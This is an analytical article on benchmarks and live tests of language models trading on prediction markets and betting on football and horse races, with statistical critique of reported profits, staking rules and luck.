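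The 15% limit per market did not prevent the models from losing related bets at the same time. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on February 6, after 17 days of correct predictions on weather and financial markets. On February 11, its account fell 9% in about five hours when several related positions settled against it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the most important factor was being right on the first purchase in a market, followed by buying more when that purchase was right. Being right on the first purchase is close to a definition of good trading, and a trader can tell only afterward whether that purchase was right. More usefully, they found that neither the number of tokens (units of text) a model read and wrote nor the amount of searching it did was related to its results. Claude, for example, used the most tokens and finished fourth.

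### Right nine times out of ten and losing money

A win rate is weak evidence of profit unless the prices paid are known. A trader who buys contracts at 93 cents and is right 90% of the time gains 7 cents on each of nine contracts and loses 93 cents on the tenth, a net loss of 30 cents per ten contracts before fees. To break even after Kalshi's fee, this trader would have to be right about 93.5% of the time.

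| Price paid | Share of bets that win | Average profit on 100 contracts, after Kalshi's fee | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 cents | 90% | −$3.46 | −3.7% |
| 93 cents | 95% | $1.54 | 1.6% |
| 50 cents | 52% | $0.25 | 0.5% |
| 25 cents | 30% | $3.68 | 14.0% |

The trader in the last row is wrong most of the time but has by far the best return. A trader with no forecasting skill can win about 90% of the time by buying only contracts that cost about 90 cents.

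There were similar cases on Polymarket. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions there, the highest rate on either exchange, but lost 1.85%. It made only 18 trades, so it must have won 5 positions out of 7 or 10 out of 14. GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% of its positions but lost almost nothing.

*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Jang, Kim and Zhang in which training an agent to pick winners made it more accurate but worsened its trading returns. The most accurate version lost 14.8%.

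### PolyBench's simulated purchases

*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) tested seven models on many more markets without risking any money. The researchers recorded 38,666 Polymarket markets between February 6 and 12, 2026, many with the order book and recent news. Only 5,097 had both and settled in time to count, the last on February 21. The models saw the prices and could skip any market. They made 36,165 predictions in all, and the simulation bought a contract only if the model's stated confidence was above 60%.

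Cheng and colleagues rank the models by "confidence-weighted return," which is the total profit on all trades divided by the total amount spent. The simulation multiplies a base stake of $10 by the model's confidence, so a confidence of 90% means spending $9. It buys from the recorded order book, starting with the cheapest offer, until the money runs out.

Suppose the book offers 10 contracts at 41 cents and plenty more at 43. The model spends $4.10 of its $9 on the first 10 and the remaining $4.90 on about 11.4 more. If the event happens, the 21.4 contracts pay $21.40, for a profit of $12.40. If the model also spends $7 on a second contract and loses it all, its confidence-weighted return is ($12.40 − $7) / $16, or about 34%.

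| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Return with equal stakes | Confidence-weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | 86% | 11.1% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 86% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | 87% | −12.4% | −9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | 84% | −15.3% | −11.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | 86% | −15.9% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | 84% | −19.4% | −17.8% |
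| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | 81% | −26.1% | −25.2% |

MiMo-V2-Flash, an open model from the phone maker Xiaomi, made the most money despite being much less accurate than Gemini 3 Flash. Trinity Large was right on only 43% of its trades but lost less than Grok 4.1 Fast, which was right on 59%. The models' choice of contracts partly explains this. Gemini labeled 28.5% of its trades "stable yield," apparently meaning near-certain contracts at high prices. These trades returned −0.1%, so they probably raised its accuracy without earning anything. MiMo used the label for 0.7% of its trades.

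Weighting by confidence improved every model's return, which Cheng and colleagues take as evidence that the models' confidence tracks, to some extent, whether they are right. But it is an odd way to size a bet, because it ignores the price. A model that is 90% confident in a 93-cent contract stakes $9, even though the contract is overpriced by its own estimate, while a model that is 70% confident in a 40-cent contract stakes only $7, even though that contract looks underpriced. Every model was also badly overconfident, with average confidence far above its accuracy. Confidence was as high on cryptocurrency markets as on politics, although the three models that Cheng and colleagues broke down by subject lost heavily on cryptocurrency and did well on politics.

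Even the two profits could easily be luck. Cheng and colleagues report Sharpe ratios (the average return per trade divided by the standard deviation of those returns) of 0.02 for MiMo and 0.01 for Gemini. MiMo's average return of 11.1% and ratio of 0.02 imply a standard deviation of roughly 550% of the stake, which is only possible if a few low-priced contracts paid off many times over. They mention single trades that returned more than 1,000%. If MiMo made about 5,100 independent trades, its average return would still be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way. The uncertainty would be larger if MiMo skipped any markets or if, as is probable, many of its trades were related.

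The profits also shrank as larger stakes used up the cheapest offers. When Cheng and colleagues raised the base stake from $10 toward $1,000, Gemini's advantage faded first, while MiMo's held up fairly well to about $500. They do not mention fees, but these trades were made before Polymarket's full fee schedule took effect.

### Real orders and simulated ones

Grok 4.1 Fast lost money in both tests, 30.8% on Kalshi in Prediction Arena and 12.1% in PolyBench. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Prediction Arena divides the loss by the money in the account, which a model can bet many times over, while PolyBench divides it by the money spent. For example, a trader who loses 5% of each dollar spent and bets the whole account five times in a row ends up down about 23%.

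PolyBench assumes that every recorded offer was still available when the model placed its order. In Prediction Arena, the exchange often rejected orders because nobody would trade at the requested price, and prices could also move while a model was generating its decision. These failures probably affect good trades more than bad ones. If news makes a 41-cent contract worth 60 cents, faster traders take the offer within seconds, but an offer at 41 cents for a contract worth 30 cents stays available. A simulation that fills both orders will therefore overstate profits.

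Simulations also don't fully capture a trader's own effect on the price. PolyBench includes the immediate effect of buying up the cheapest offers, although it recorded only the top five price levels. It cannot show how other traders would have responded. Results from real orders reflect any such response, but Prediction Arena's orders were too small to cause much of a reaction.

PolyBench has the larger sample, but it covers a single week and many of its contracts depend on the same events. A fall in the price of Bitcoin, for example, can settle contracts on many price levels at once. Prediction Arena lasted much longer but produced only about 117 settled positions per model on Kalshi, mostly on weather. Its six losses are also not independent, since the models traded the same markets at the same time with the same search tool.

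One week of results can be misleading. Grok 4.20's account peaked on February 6, the day PolyBench began recording. It was then up 15.5% after less than four weeks, close to MiMo's result in PolyBench, but a month later it was down 20%.

### Newer models and better staking rules

All the models in PolyBench, and those that traded for the full eight weeks in Prediction Arena, came out before the middle of February 2026. Zhang and colleagues added four newer models in March, but only for three days and with simulated money. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%, but three days is too short to judge either model.

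Tao and colleagues simulated trades by models from later in 2026 on their September questions from Polymarket and Kalshi. Whenever a model's forecast was more than five points from the price, the simulation bought $1 of the side the model favored, paying half the spread and Kalshi's fee. When the simulation sold at the next forecast, usually two days later, all four models lost money, three of them significantly. Prices tended to move away from the models' forecasts, the opposite of what would happen if the forecasts had reflected information before prices did. Holding the contracts to settlement reduced the losses but produced no profits. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could see the prices and choose its own trades, it made no significant profit.

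These results conflict with the simulated profits that Gu and colleagues reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a much larger set of markets. Their staking rule, which bets more when the forecast is further from the price, may explain part of the difference. On the same Gemini 3.1 Pro forecasts, this rule returned 38.9%, while betting only on the largest disagreements returned about 9%. Full Kelly betting lost all of Gemini's and Claude's money and multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's more than 13-fold, but the confidence interval for that gain is so wide that the figure is almost meaningless.

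Wang and colleagues also tested staking rules on a fixed set of forecasts, which came from their own trading program on Polymarket:

| Rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 whenever the forecast is above the price | 58 | −10.7% |
| Same trades, stakes proportional to the gap | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 when the gap is more than five points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 after checks for stale prices, low confidence, thin trading and related bets | 42 | −4.7% |
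| Same checks, with stakes based on a quarter of the Kelly amount | 42 | 15.9% |

Wang and colleagues found that staking in proportion to the disagreement was the worst rule, although Gu and colleagues found it the best. Wang and colleagues used a slightly different version, in which the dollars staked were proportional to the gap instead of the number of contracts, which puts more money into cheap contracts. The quality of the forecasts probably matters more. Larger stakes on larger disagreements help only if those disagreements are informative, and these forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 50% every time. With forecasts that poor, a profit of $131 on 42 trades is weak evidence that the final rule works, especially since some positions had not yet settled.

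Language models did better in a narrower test. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), four agents forecast economic growth for the first quarter of 2026, and all four made a simulated profit against Polymarket's prices. But all of these bets depended on a single published number, so a trader who was right about it would have profited repeatedly for two months. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's public forecast would also have made money, so a trader did not need a language model to profit in this market. The agents did beat the Atlanta Fed's model in three cases out of four.

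There is much less evidence from real accounts. Gu and colleagues ran a forecasting agent on Kalshi with real money for a month and call its return "very encouraging," though they call the run a feasibility test and warn against treating it as trading advice. Wang and colleagues' program had made $53.92 on Polymarket from 20 predictions, with $251 still in open positions. Profits like these show that a program can place orders and make money for a while, as Grok 4.20 also did in its first weeks.

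## Betting on a Premier League season

A football season lasts much longer than most of these trading tests and gives a bettor hundreds of similar events to learn from. KellyBench, published in April 2026 by the company General Reasoning, gives a language model money to bet on a replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Grady and colleagues tested five models from early 2026 on it, running each five times. All five lost money on average, for several reasons, only some of which concern forecasting.

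### How the replay works

The model starts with £220, Premier League results going back to 1993, bookmakers' odds from 2002 onward, and player statistics from the major European leagues. It can write and run programs but has no internet access. On each of 120 matchdays, it receives the day's fixtures and odds and can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or total goals above or below 2.5. It must place at least one bet per matchday, which can be as small as a penny. It then receives the day's results and player statistics, which it can use to improve its forecasts.

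The reward for each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll. A fall from £220 to £192, for example, counts as ln(192 / 220), or −0.136. Over the season, the rewards add up to ln(final bankroll / starting bankroll), the quantity that Kelly staking maximizes.

The model bets at closing odds, which bookmakers offer shortly before kickoff. These odds are hard to beat because bettors have had days to react to injuries and team news. The starting lineups may also be public by then, but KellyBench does not show them to the model.

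The season ended before the models' knowledge cutoffs, so their training data could have included the results. Grady and colleagues told the models to follow a rule-based strategy instead of intuition or lose their bankroll. GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, but bet according to its statistical model. The earlier test on Metaculus questions showed that such instructions are an unreliable safeguard. Any leaked results would have helped the models, so leakage can't explain their losses.

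### Three profitable runs out of 25

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything | Extra log loss compared with the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 | 0.080 |

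Returns are changes in the bankroll. Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. The last column covers only the bets each model placed. Every model was less accurate than the odds on those bets.

Three runs made a profit, one each by GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) covered the first version of the test, which had eight models and only three runs of each. Grady and colleagues later dropped three models that could not reliably finish a season. Arcee's Trinity model placed no bets in two of its three runs.

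GPT-5.4's first place depended heavily on one bet. Late in its best run, after ten losing bets in a row, it staked £8.64 at odds of 10.0 on the game between Arsenal and Aston Villa and won £77.76, more than the run's profit of about £75. If the bet had lost and later stakes had stayed the same, GPT-5.4's average return over the five runs would have been about −16%.

### What the margin costs

If the bookmaker spreads the 5.3% margin evenly over the possible results, someone who bets at random gets back on average 1 / 1.053 of each pound staked, or 95.0 pence, a loss of 5.0 pence.

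The loss of bankroll can be far larger, because a bettor stakes the same money again and again. This is what random betting would cost over 120 matchdays:

| Share of the bankroll staked each matchday | Total staked, as a multiple of the starting bankroll | Average loss of bankroll |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 6% |
| 5% | 5.2 | 26% |
| 10% | 9.0 | 45% |
| 20% | 14.0 | 70% |

These are averages over many seasons. With large stakes the typical bettor does worse, because a few very lucky ones pull up the average.

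GPT-5.4 lost 7.9%, which is what a random bettor would lose by staking about 1.4% of the bankroll each matchday. In most of its runs it staked 4% to 8% on each bet, and it placed 115 bets per run on average. Random bets of that size and number would have lost roughly 21% to 37%, so GPT-5.4's choices may have been somewhat better than random, even allowing for the Aston Villa bet. The margin could therefore account for all of its loss. The margin can't plausibly account for Kimi's loss of 89.6%, because a random bettor would have to stake about 37% of the bankroll every matchday to lose that much on average.

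A real bettor could also bet at a lower margin. Margins in the data ranged from 2% to 7%, and at 2% a random bettor loses on average only 2 pence per pound staked. Grady and colleagues chose odds in the middle of that range and plan to use exchange odds in a later version.

### How the forecasts went wrong

In the season's first match, Burnley, just promoted from the second division, hosted Manchester City, the champions. In one run, Claude's statistical model gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of winning, while the odds of 8.0 implied a 12.5% chance. According to the forecast, each pound bet on Burnley would earn an average profit of 0.401 × 8 − 1, or £2.21. Claude staked £17 on Burnley, £6 on a draw and £5 on fewer than 2.5 goals. It lost all three bets, which cut its bankroll by 12.7%.

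Claude then realized that its model relied too heavily on how often home teams win in general. It rebuilt the model to forecast goals and adjusted the resulting probabilities toward the bookmaker's odds, much as Benter had done with horse racing. The bankroll recovered from a low of £135 to £219, almost exactly where it started.

The models corrected themselves like this in only a few runs. In 22 of the 25, the model had no general way of handling promoted teams. Luton, for example, had not played in the top division since 1992, so there was no Premier League record to learn from. In one run, Kimi rated bottom-placed Sheffield United by the club's win rate since 1993 and estimated that backing them would make £2.33 per pound. In another, Gemini trained a forecaster on only five columns of bookmakers' odds, and the run lost 63.6%. Such a forecaster has no information that the bookmakers lack,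 so it can disagree with them only by correcting a bias in the odds or because of noise.

The bets that look most attractive to a forecaster, even a good one, are disproportionately those where the forecast is too high. In one run, GPT-5.4 built a model with a log loss of 0.974, very close to the closing odds' 0.971. But over its five runs, GPT-5.4 was 0.016 worse than the odds on the bets it placed. The two gaps cover different matches, though they fit the idea that betting where a forecast disagrees with the odds selects the forecaster's mistakes. In the run with the accurate model, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no edge and bet a penny at a time on 60% of matchdays, which was sensible given those odds.

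### How one run lost its bankroll

Other losses had little to do with football. In one run, Kimi K2.5 built a forecaster that combined many small decision trees and drew on 18 statistics. It also wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount. But it never ran the program that produced the forecasts, so the staking function had no forecasts to use.

As the run went on, Kimi lost the ability to write properly formatted commands. It sent the same fragment of punctuation about fifty times in a row. It wrote, "The bash command keeps returning empty," and then sent the fragment again. Finally, one garbled command placed £251 on Burnley against Luton. The bet was 98% of the bankroll, which until then had been about 16% above its starting level, and the run ended in bankruptcy.

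Kimi's own function could never have produced a stake of more than a quarter of the bankroll. Even at full Kelly, a bettor offered odds of 2.0 should stake 98% only if they are 99% sure of winning. The run shows that Kimi could not carry out a long task reliably, but it provides no evidence of how well Kimi forecasts football.

Similar gaps between plan and execution were common. In seven runs, the model wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it, and in nine it had no systematic way of setting stakes, though the two groups may overlap. In eight runs, the model declared the season over before it ended. Runs in which the model kept retraining its forecaster lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for those in which it never changed anything. Retraining may not explain all of the difference, since the stronger models were also the ones that adapted.

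### Research papers, expert advice and a model from 1997

Grady and colleagues consulted people who had worked at quantitative betting funds and wrote a 52-point rubric for judging the strategies. Strategies earn points for staking a fraction of the Kelly amount, letting estimates of team strength change over time, and allowing for false discoveries after testing many ideas. Claude had the highest average score, 26.5%, or about 14 points, and GPT-5.4 scored 22.3%. Most runs used only team results and ignored the player statistics.

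Claude's average final bankroll was lower than in its original five runs when it had a research report and over 30 papers on sports forecasting, and also when it worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming scaffold. Each change was tested in three runs. When Claude could see the rubric, its score rose to 55.0% and its average return to −0.7%. That is encouraging, but it comes from only three runs, and returns in the original five ranged from −44.7% to +21.5%.

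A much older approach did about as well as the better models. In 1997, the statisticians Mark Dixon and Stuart Coles published a football model that gives each team an attacking and a defensive strength, with more weight on recent matches. These strengths and home advantage determine how many goals each side can expect. If the home side expects 1.6 goals and the away side 1.1, and goals follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of a 1–1 draw is 0.323 × 0.366, or 11.8%. Adding up the probabilities of all possible scores gives a 49% chance of a home win, 25% of a draw and 26% of an away win. Dixon and Coles then adjust the probabilities of the lowest scores, for which this calculation is slightly off.

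Betting with this model lost 15.4%. It did better than GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi but worse than GPT-5.4 and Claude, although Grady and colleagues write at one point that it beat every language model. A person with two years' experience of football modelling, who had a week to work on the task, made 5.1%. This bettor tried about 260 statistics, kept fewer than ten, and placed only 39 bets. The strategy had a 38% chance of losing money according to its own probabilities, so its profit does not show that the odds could be beaten. An AI researcher new to betting lost 4.3%.

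Even a profitable language model would have needed a large bankroll to cover the cost of running it. Grady and colleagues estimate that one run of a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000. At a 34% return, the bankroll would have to be nearly $6,000 to cover that.

### Newer models on Japanese horse races

The KellyBench models are old by the standards of late 2026. *JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models and configurations, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, on 324 Japanese horse races from early 2024. It disguised the names of horses and jockeys to make results hard to recall, and hid the betting odds. In the main test, each model wrote a program to predict the races and could revise it after each race day. A fixed rule then placed the bets, so no model could lose its bankroll through a garbled command.

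Accuracy is measured here by how much probability a forecaster gives the winner, compared with giving every horse the same chance:

| Forecaster | Log gain | Factor by which the winner's probability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Closing odds | 0.757 | 2.13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.525 | 1.69 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.523 | 1.69 |
| Regression trained on 20,730 races | 0.462 | 1.59 |
| Equal chances | 0 | 1.00 |

Six of the 29 beat the regression, so the best models, given a small sample of past races, can now do better than a simple specialist model. But the regression used only 18 hand-built statistics. A similar regression scored 0.470 when it used statistics like those the language models chose and learned from just 100 races. All the models and regressions were far behind the closing odds, which include the opinions of bettors who had seen information withheld from the models.

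All 29 lost money on average, and only 13 of 145 runs made a profit. The racing association keeps about 20% of the money bet, nearly four times KellyBench's margin. Betting the same amount on GPT-6 Astra's top choice in every race would have lost 7.8% of the money staked, compared with 19.4% for betting on the favorite. Without the 20% charge, Astra's choices would have gained about 15%, and at a margin like KellyBench's, about 9%. Astra's choices may therefore have reflected information that the odds did not. But because those choices won about 30% of races, luck can shift the return on 324 bets by 15 percentage points or more in either direction.

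The results here also show more clearly how bettors can end up betting on their own mistakes. They can be well calibrated, or even underconfident, across all races and still be badly overconfident on the ones they bet on. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash forecast races directly, without writing a program, it gave its top choices an average chance of 17.9%, and 22.1% of them won, so it was too cautious overall. But it gave the choices that looked underpriced at the odds an average chance of 17.5%, and only 7.2% of those won.

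In a separate test, Xie and colleagues showed the models the odds, and every model changed its forecast to roughly match the market's. It is still unknown whether any of these models can improve on racing odds they have seen.

### The 2026 World Cup

KellyBench and JockeyBench mostly test whether a model can build a statistical forecaster. KellyBench tells models to set aside their intuition about football. Claude sometimes followed its statistical model on promoted teams even after recognizing that the forecast was implausible. Tests on the 2026 World Cup came closer to measuring broad knowledge, because the models could use everything they knew and the matches had not been played yet.

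*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested four models on all 104 matches. The models forecast each match about a day ahead, with web search and an imaginary $100 to bet on it. The Brier scores here add up the squared errors for a win, a draw and a loss, so they are higher than those in earlier sections. A forecast that gives each result a one-third chance scores 0.667.

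| Forecaster | Brier score | Total staked | Profit per dollar staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker odds | 0.4688 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | $1,519 | −18.1% |
| Grok | 0.4706 | $6,305 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | $1,471 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | $8,660 | +3.7% |

The best models did almost as well as the bookmakers' odds, but they could look those odds up. Their probabilities for a win by the first-listed team correlated with the bookmakers' at 0.97 to 0.99, and all four chose the same result as most likely in 92% of matches.

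Three models made a profit, mainly because favorites won more often than usual. Betting $100 on the favorite in every match would have made $1,041, or 10.0%, without any forecasting. Claude had the best Brier score of the four and the worst return. It mentioned the odds in every forecast, yet 58% of its bets were not on the result the odds favored, and those bets lost 24%. Ding and colleagues write that every model lost money betting against the market, but by their figures Grok gained 33% on such bets. Grok made only five of them, too few to draw a conclusion from.

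A second live test, *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), covered the same matches with seven models, with and without web search. Search improved their Brier scores by only 0.023. National teams change slowly, so a model can forecast a match fairly well from what it learned in training. On the short-lived markets in Bridgewater's live test, by contrast, models without search did very poorly.

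Bookmakers also know how strong the teams are. *12个国产AI猜了100场球* (刘, 2026), an article in the business news outlet Yicai, reported that twelve Chinese models correctly called 65.7% of results in the first 100 matches, compared with 58.9% for human users of a prediction game. But in Ding and colleagues' data, the bookmakers' favorite was the right pick in 68.3% of all 104 matches.

To profit from general knowledge in a sport like football, a model would have to use information missing from the specialists' data, such as a dispute in the squad or a manager's plan to rest players, and bet before the odds move. This is hardest at closing odds, because everyone else has had time to read the same reports. None of these tests had a model bet days before a match and then checked whether the odds on its picks had shortened by closing, which would be a more sensitive sign of an edge than a season's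 profit.

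## Profits of AI forecasting companies

Most language models lost money in the public tests, but some people who build forecasting systems report large gains. Theo Summer, the founder of the forecasting company Preseen, told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Agarwal (2026), in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions*, puts the total at roughly $1.9 million and writes that Summer made it before Preseen was a company. Agarwal led Preseen's first funding round, so both sources for the claim have a stake in the company. Neither account describes individual trades.

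### Could $35 become $2 million by luck?

Call a market fair if every contract costs exactly what it pays out on average. In such a market, a trader who starts with $35 and never borrows or adds money has an average final balance of $35, whatever contracts, stakes and stopping point they choose. Let p be the chance of ending with at least $2 million. The lucky cases alone contribute at least p × $2,000,000 to the average, and no other case can contribute less than zero, because the balance can't go negative. So

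p × $2,000,000 ≤ $35

and p is at most about 1 in 57,000. By the same reasoning, the chance of multiplying any stake K times in a fair market is at most 1/K.

A gambler can get close to this limit by betting everything each time. Sixteen straight wins on 50-cent contracts multiply the stake by 65,536, and the chance of that is 1 in 65,536. Betting on favorites has similar odds, since at 90 cents it takes 104 straight wins, which has a chance of about 1 in 57,000. Kalshi's fee raises the price of a 50-cent contract to 51.75 cents, so the gambler needs 17 wins instead of 16, which halves the chance of success.

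The bound applies to all the money a trader has put at risk. If Summer had deposited $1,035 and lost $1,000 before his winning run, the multiple would be about 1,900, which is much easier to reach by luck. Alexander calls the $35 "seed money," but neither he nor Agarwal rules out earlier losses.

The bigger difficulty is that people heard about Summer because he won. If a million traders each tried to turn $35 into $2 million by betting at fair prices, as many as 17 could be expected to succeed. But few traders are that reckless, and cautious ones have almost no chance of such a gain by luck. Someone who makes 3,000 even-money bets, staking 5% of the balance each time, has about a 1 in 20 million chance of multiplying the balance by 57,000. Summer's trade history would therefore be much better evidence than his final balance, because it would show whether he made a few all-or-nothing bets,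 which would look like luck, or thousands of small ones.

The chance that a big winner is skilled also depends on how common skill is. Suppose one trader in 1,000 has a system with a 1% chance of such a gain. Skill would then produce one big winner per 100,000 traders. If all the other traders gambled everything, luck would produce up to 1.75 more, and a big winner would more likely be lucky than skilled. If only one in 100 of them gambled that way, skilled winners would outnumber lucky ones by 57 to 1. The second case seems more realistic. Preseen's high places in Metaculus tournaments also point to skill, since luck on Kalshi does not help a bot there.

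Summer probably had a real advantage, but it may not have come from better forecasting. Inside information, faster access to news or a way to exploit mismatched prices could also have let Summer beat the 1/K bound.

### Stock picks and simulated bets

FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Its published stock record comes from a simulated portfolio. On August 5, 2025, its system forecast the finances of every company in the S&P 500. The portfolio bought the shares that looked most undervalued and bet against those that looked most overvalued, with the two sides balanced by industry. According to FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?*, by May 2026 the portfolio had an annualized alpha (the return not explained by market movements) of 21% and a Sharpe ratio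 of 3.1.

If that ratio is annual, as is usual, the portfolio's average return over nine months was about 3.1 × √0.75, or 2.7, standard errors above zero. A portfolio with no edge would do that well about once in 270 tries. That is impressive for a single portfolio, but if 100 companies had each published one, there would be a 31% chance that at least one did as well by luck. Real trading would also have incurred costs, including fees for borrowing shares to bet against.

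The company's head, Dan Schwarz, gives a more cautious account of its prediction market trades than the one Alexander heard. In The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an edited interview, he says that FutureSearch has made hundreds of trades and that its profitability "fluctuates wildly." He also suggests that using an AI to move a price even a little already amounts to claiming that the AI outperforms the crowd. Moving the price doesn't show that this claim is true, because any large enough purchase moves the price, whether or not the buyer is right.

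Lightning Rod Labs, which trains small forecasting models, ran a live test of its model Foresight-32B on 251 Polymarket questions. Foresight-32B beat the other language models tested but was less accurate than the market price. Its Brier score was 0.199 (lower is better), compared with 0.170 for the market price and 0.253 for Qwen3-32B, the open model that the company trained on fewer than 10,000 examples to make Foresight-32B. The models could not see the price. The test used every question open on July 25, 2025 that was due to settle within a month, had at least $1,000 of trading and was priced between 5% and 95%.

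In a simulation, each model bought one contract whenever it disagreed with the price by more than its own calibration error, which was 6 points for Foresight. Foresight made a profit despite being less accurate than the price, and so did OpenAI's o3. But the company apparently measured the calibration error on the same 251 questions, so no trader could have used this rule in July. Luck also matters, because at fair prices the total profit or loss on 251 such bets would have a standard deviation of about $6.50, on contracts that pay $1 each.

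Lightning Rod Labs' *Prediction Market Betting* gives GPT-5 a Brier score of 0.207 on these questions and reports that frontier models lost money. But according to the company's original account, GPT-5 came out after the test had begun and did not take part, and o3 made a profit.

### Profits without better forecasts than top humans

Bots now score about the same as the best human forecasters on Metaculus, so a bot making millions may seem surprising. Alexander's first explanation is that the best humans probably make money too. Michigan Public (2026) profiled Logan Sudeith, a former financial risk analyst who trades on Kalshi and Polymarket for about 100 hours a week and says he made $100,000 in a month. That is roughly $230 an hour, though reporters found him because he was winning. Schwarz, however, says it is "not really clear" that superforecasters can beat the market, and that hedge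 funds are so secretive that outsiders would probably never hear if they did. The public record may therefore be missing successful traders who keep quiet, as well as unsuccessful ones who have little reason to publicize their results.

Alexander also argues that AI systems are faster and more diligent than people. A person may need hours to find a mispriced market and work out how much to bet, and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this for hundreds of markets a week.

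A trade in a small market can be worthwhile for a program but not for a person, even if their forecasts are equally accurate. If the order book has room for a $300 bet with an expected return of 5%, the expected profit is $15. A person who spends three hours on it would make $5 an hour. FutureSearch estimates that its system researches and forecasts a Kalshi question for about 60 cents, which would leave $14.40.

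Preseen's system takes about fifteen minutes per forecast, according to Agarwal, which is quick compared with a human researcher but much too slow to compete with algorithms that trade on a headline within milliseconds. A high-frequency trader commenting on Alexander's article at Astral Codex Ten points out that faster trading does not always earn more, because of spreads, fees and disputes over how a contract should settle. A trader who predicts an event correctly can therefore still lose money. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that Kalshi leaves settlement disputes to its staff, while Polymarket relies on a vote by holders of a cryptocurrency.

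Alexander's third reason, which he calls the most speculative, is that AI may be especially good at finance, where data are plentiful. His main evidence is that Preseen's bot beat every human in Metaculus's Market Pulse contest. FutureSearch's paper portfolio fits this idea, but neither result involved real money. He mentions a third company, Mantic, only for its rankings in the Metaculus Cup.

### How much money the markets can absorb

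Repeated bets with a modest edge can multiply a bankroll quickly. If a trader keeps finding 50-cent contracts that have a 60% chance of paying out, full Kelly betting stakes 17% of the bankroll on each one after Kalshi's fee. About 800 such bets, or fewer than four a day over seven months, would typically multiply the bankroll by 57,000.

The first of these bets would be $6, but they would exceed $300,000 by the time the bankroll reached $2 million, which is more than most markets could absorb. If the trader can put at most $3,000 into each market, the average profit is about $480 per market, and making $2 million takes around 4,200 markets, or 140 a week. Summer's gain is therefore consistent with Alexander's description of an AI betting on hundreds of markets a week, if the AI could find errors of about ten points that often.

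FutureSearch's simulated Kalshi portfolio illustrates these limits. On February 26, 2026, the company forecast 153 markets and found 24 contracts worth buying. It divided an imaginary $100,000 equally among them, up to $4,167 each, but the order book showed that it could invest only about $50,000 at acceptable prices. The last column below shows the expected profit, before fees, if the forecast is right and every contract costs the listed price.

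| Contract | Price of Yes | Forecast | Side bought | Amount invested | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US controls part of Greenland before January 2027 | 41% | 10% | No | $4,167 | $2,190 |
| OpenAI has a top-ranked model this year | 59% | 85% | Yes | $4,167 | $1,840 |
| xAI has a top-ranked model this year | 50% | 78% | Yes | $576 | $320 |
| Annual inflation of exactly 2.8% in May | 26% | 16% | No | $90 | $12 |
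| More than 12 SpaceX launches in February | 6% | 45% | Yes | $60 | $390 |

The forecaster disagreed most with the market on SpaceX launches, where there was room to bet only $60. Even that may not have been a real opportunity. February had two days left and anyone could count the launches so far, so the forecaster was more likely than the traders to have missed something. FutureSearch's rule against markets that settle within ten days should also have excluded this contract.

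The Greenland bet also looks doubtful because the same set of forecasts includes a contract with almost the same title, priced at 15% instead of 41%. If the terms were the same, a trader could have bought No on the 41% contract and Yes on the 15% one for about 74 cents and collected a dollar whatever the outcome. If the terms differed, the forecaster may have misread them.

FutureSearch's *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* gives no later results, so it shows how much the system could have invested but not whether it would have made money. The bets were also less varied than they look, since about 31% of the money depended at least partly on one Senate primary in Texas.

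Small markets have little trading, even combined. The Asterisk analysis counted 2,821 markets on risks such as wars, with $3.8 billion in total trading. The median market had $82,000, so the smaller half had at most about $116 million, or 3% of the total.

Alexander asked Summer whether he could repeat his gain over the next seven months, which would have turned $2 million into more than $100 billion. That is several times what Kalshi's users traded in the year to February 2026. Summer said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and other people with similar systems were now competing for the rest.

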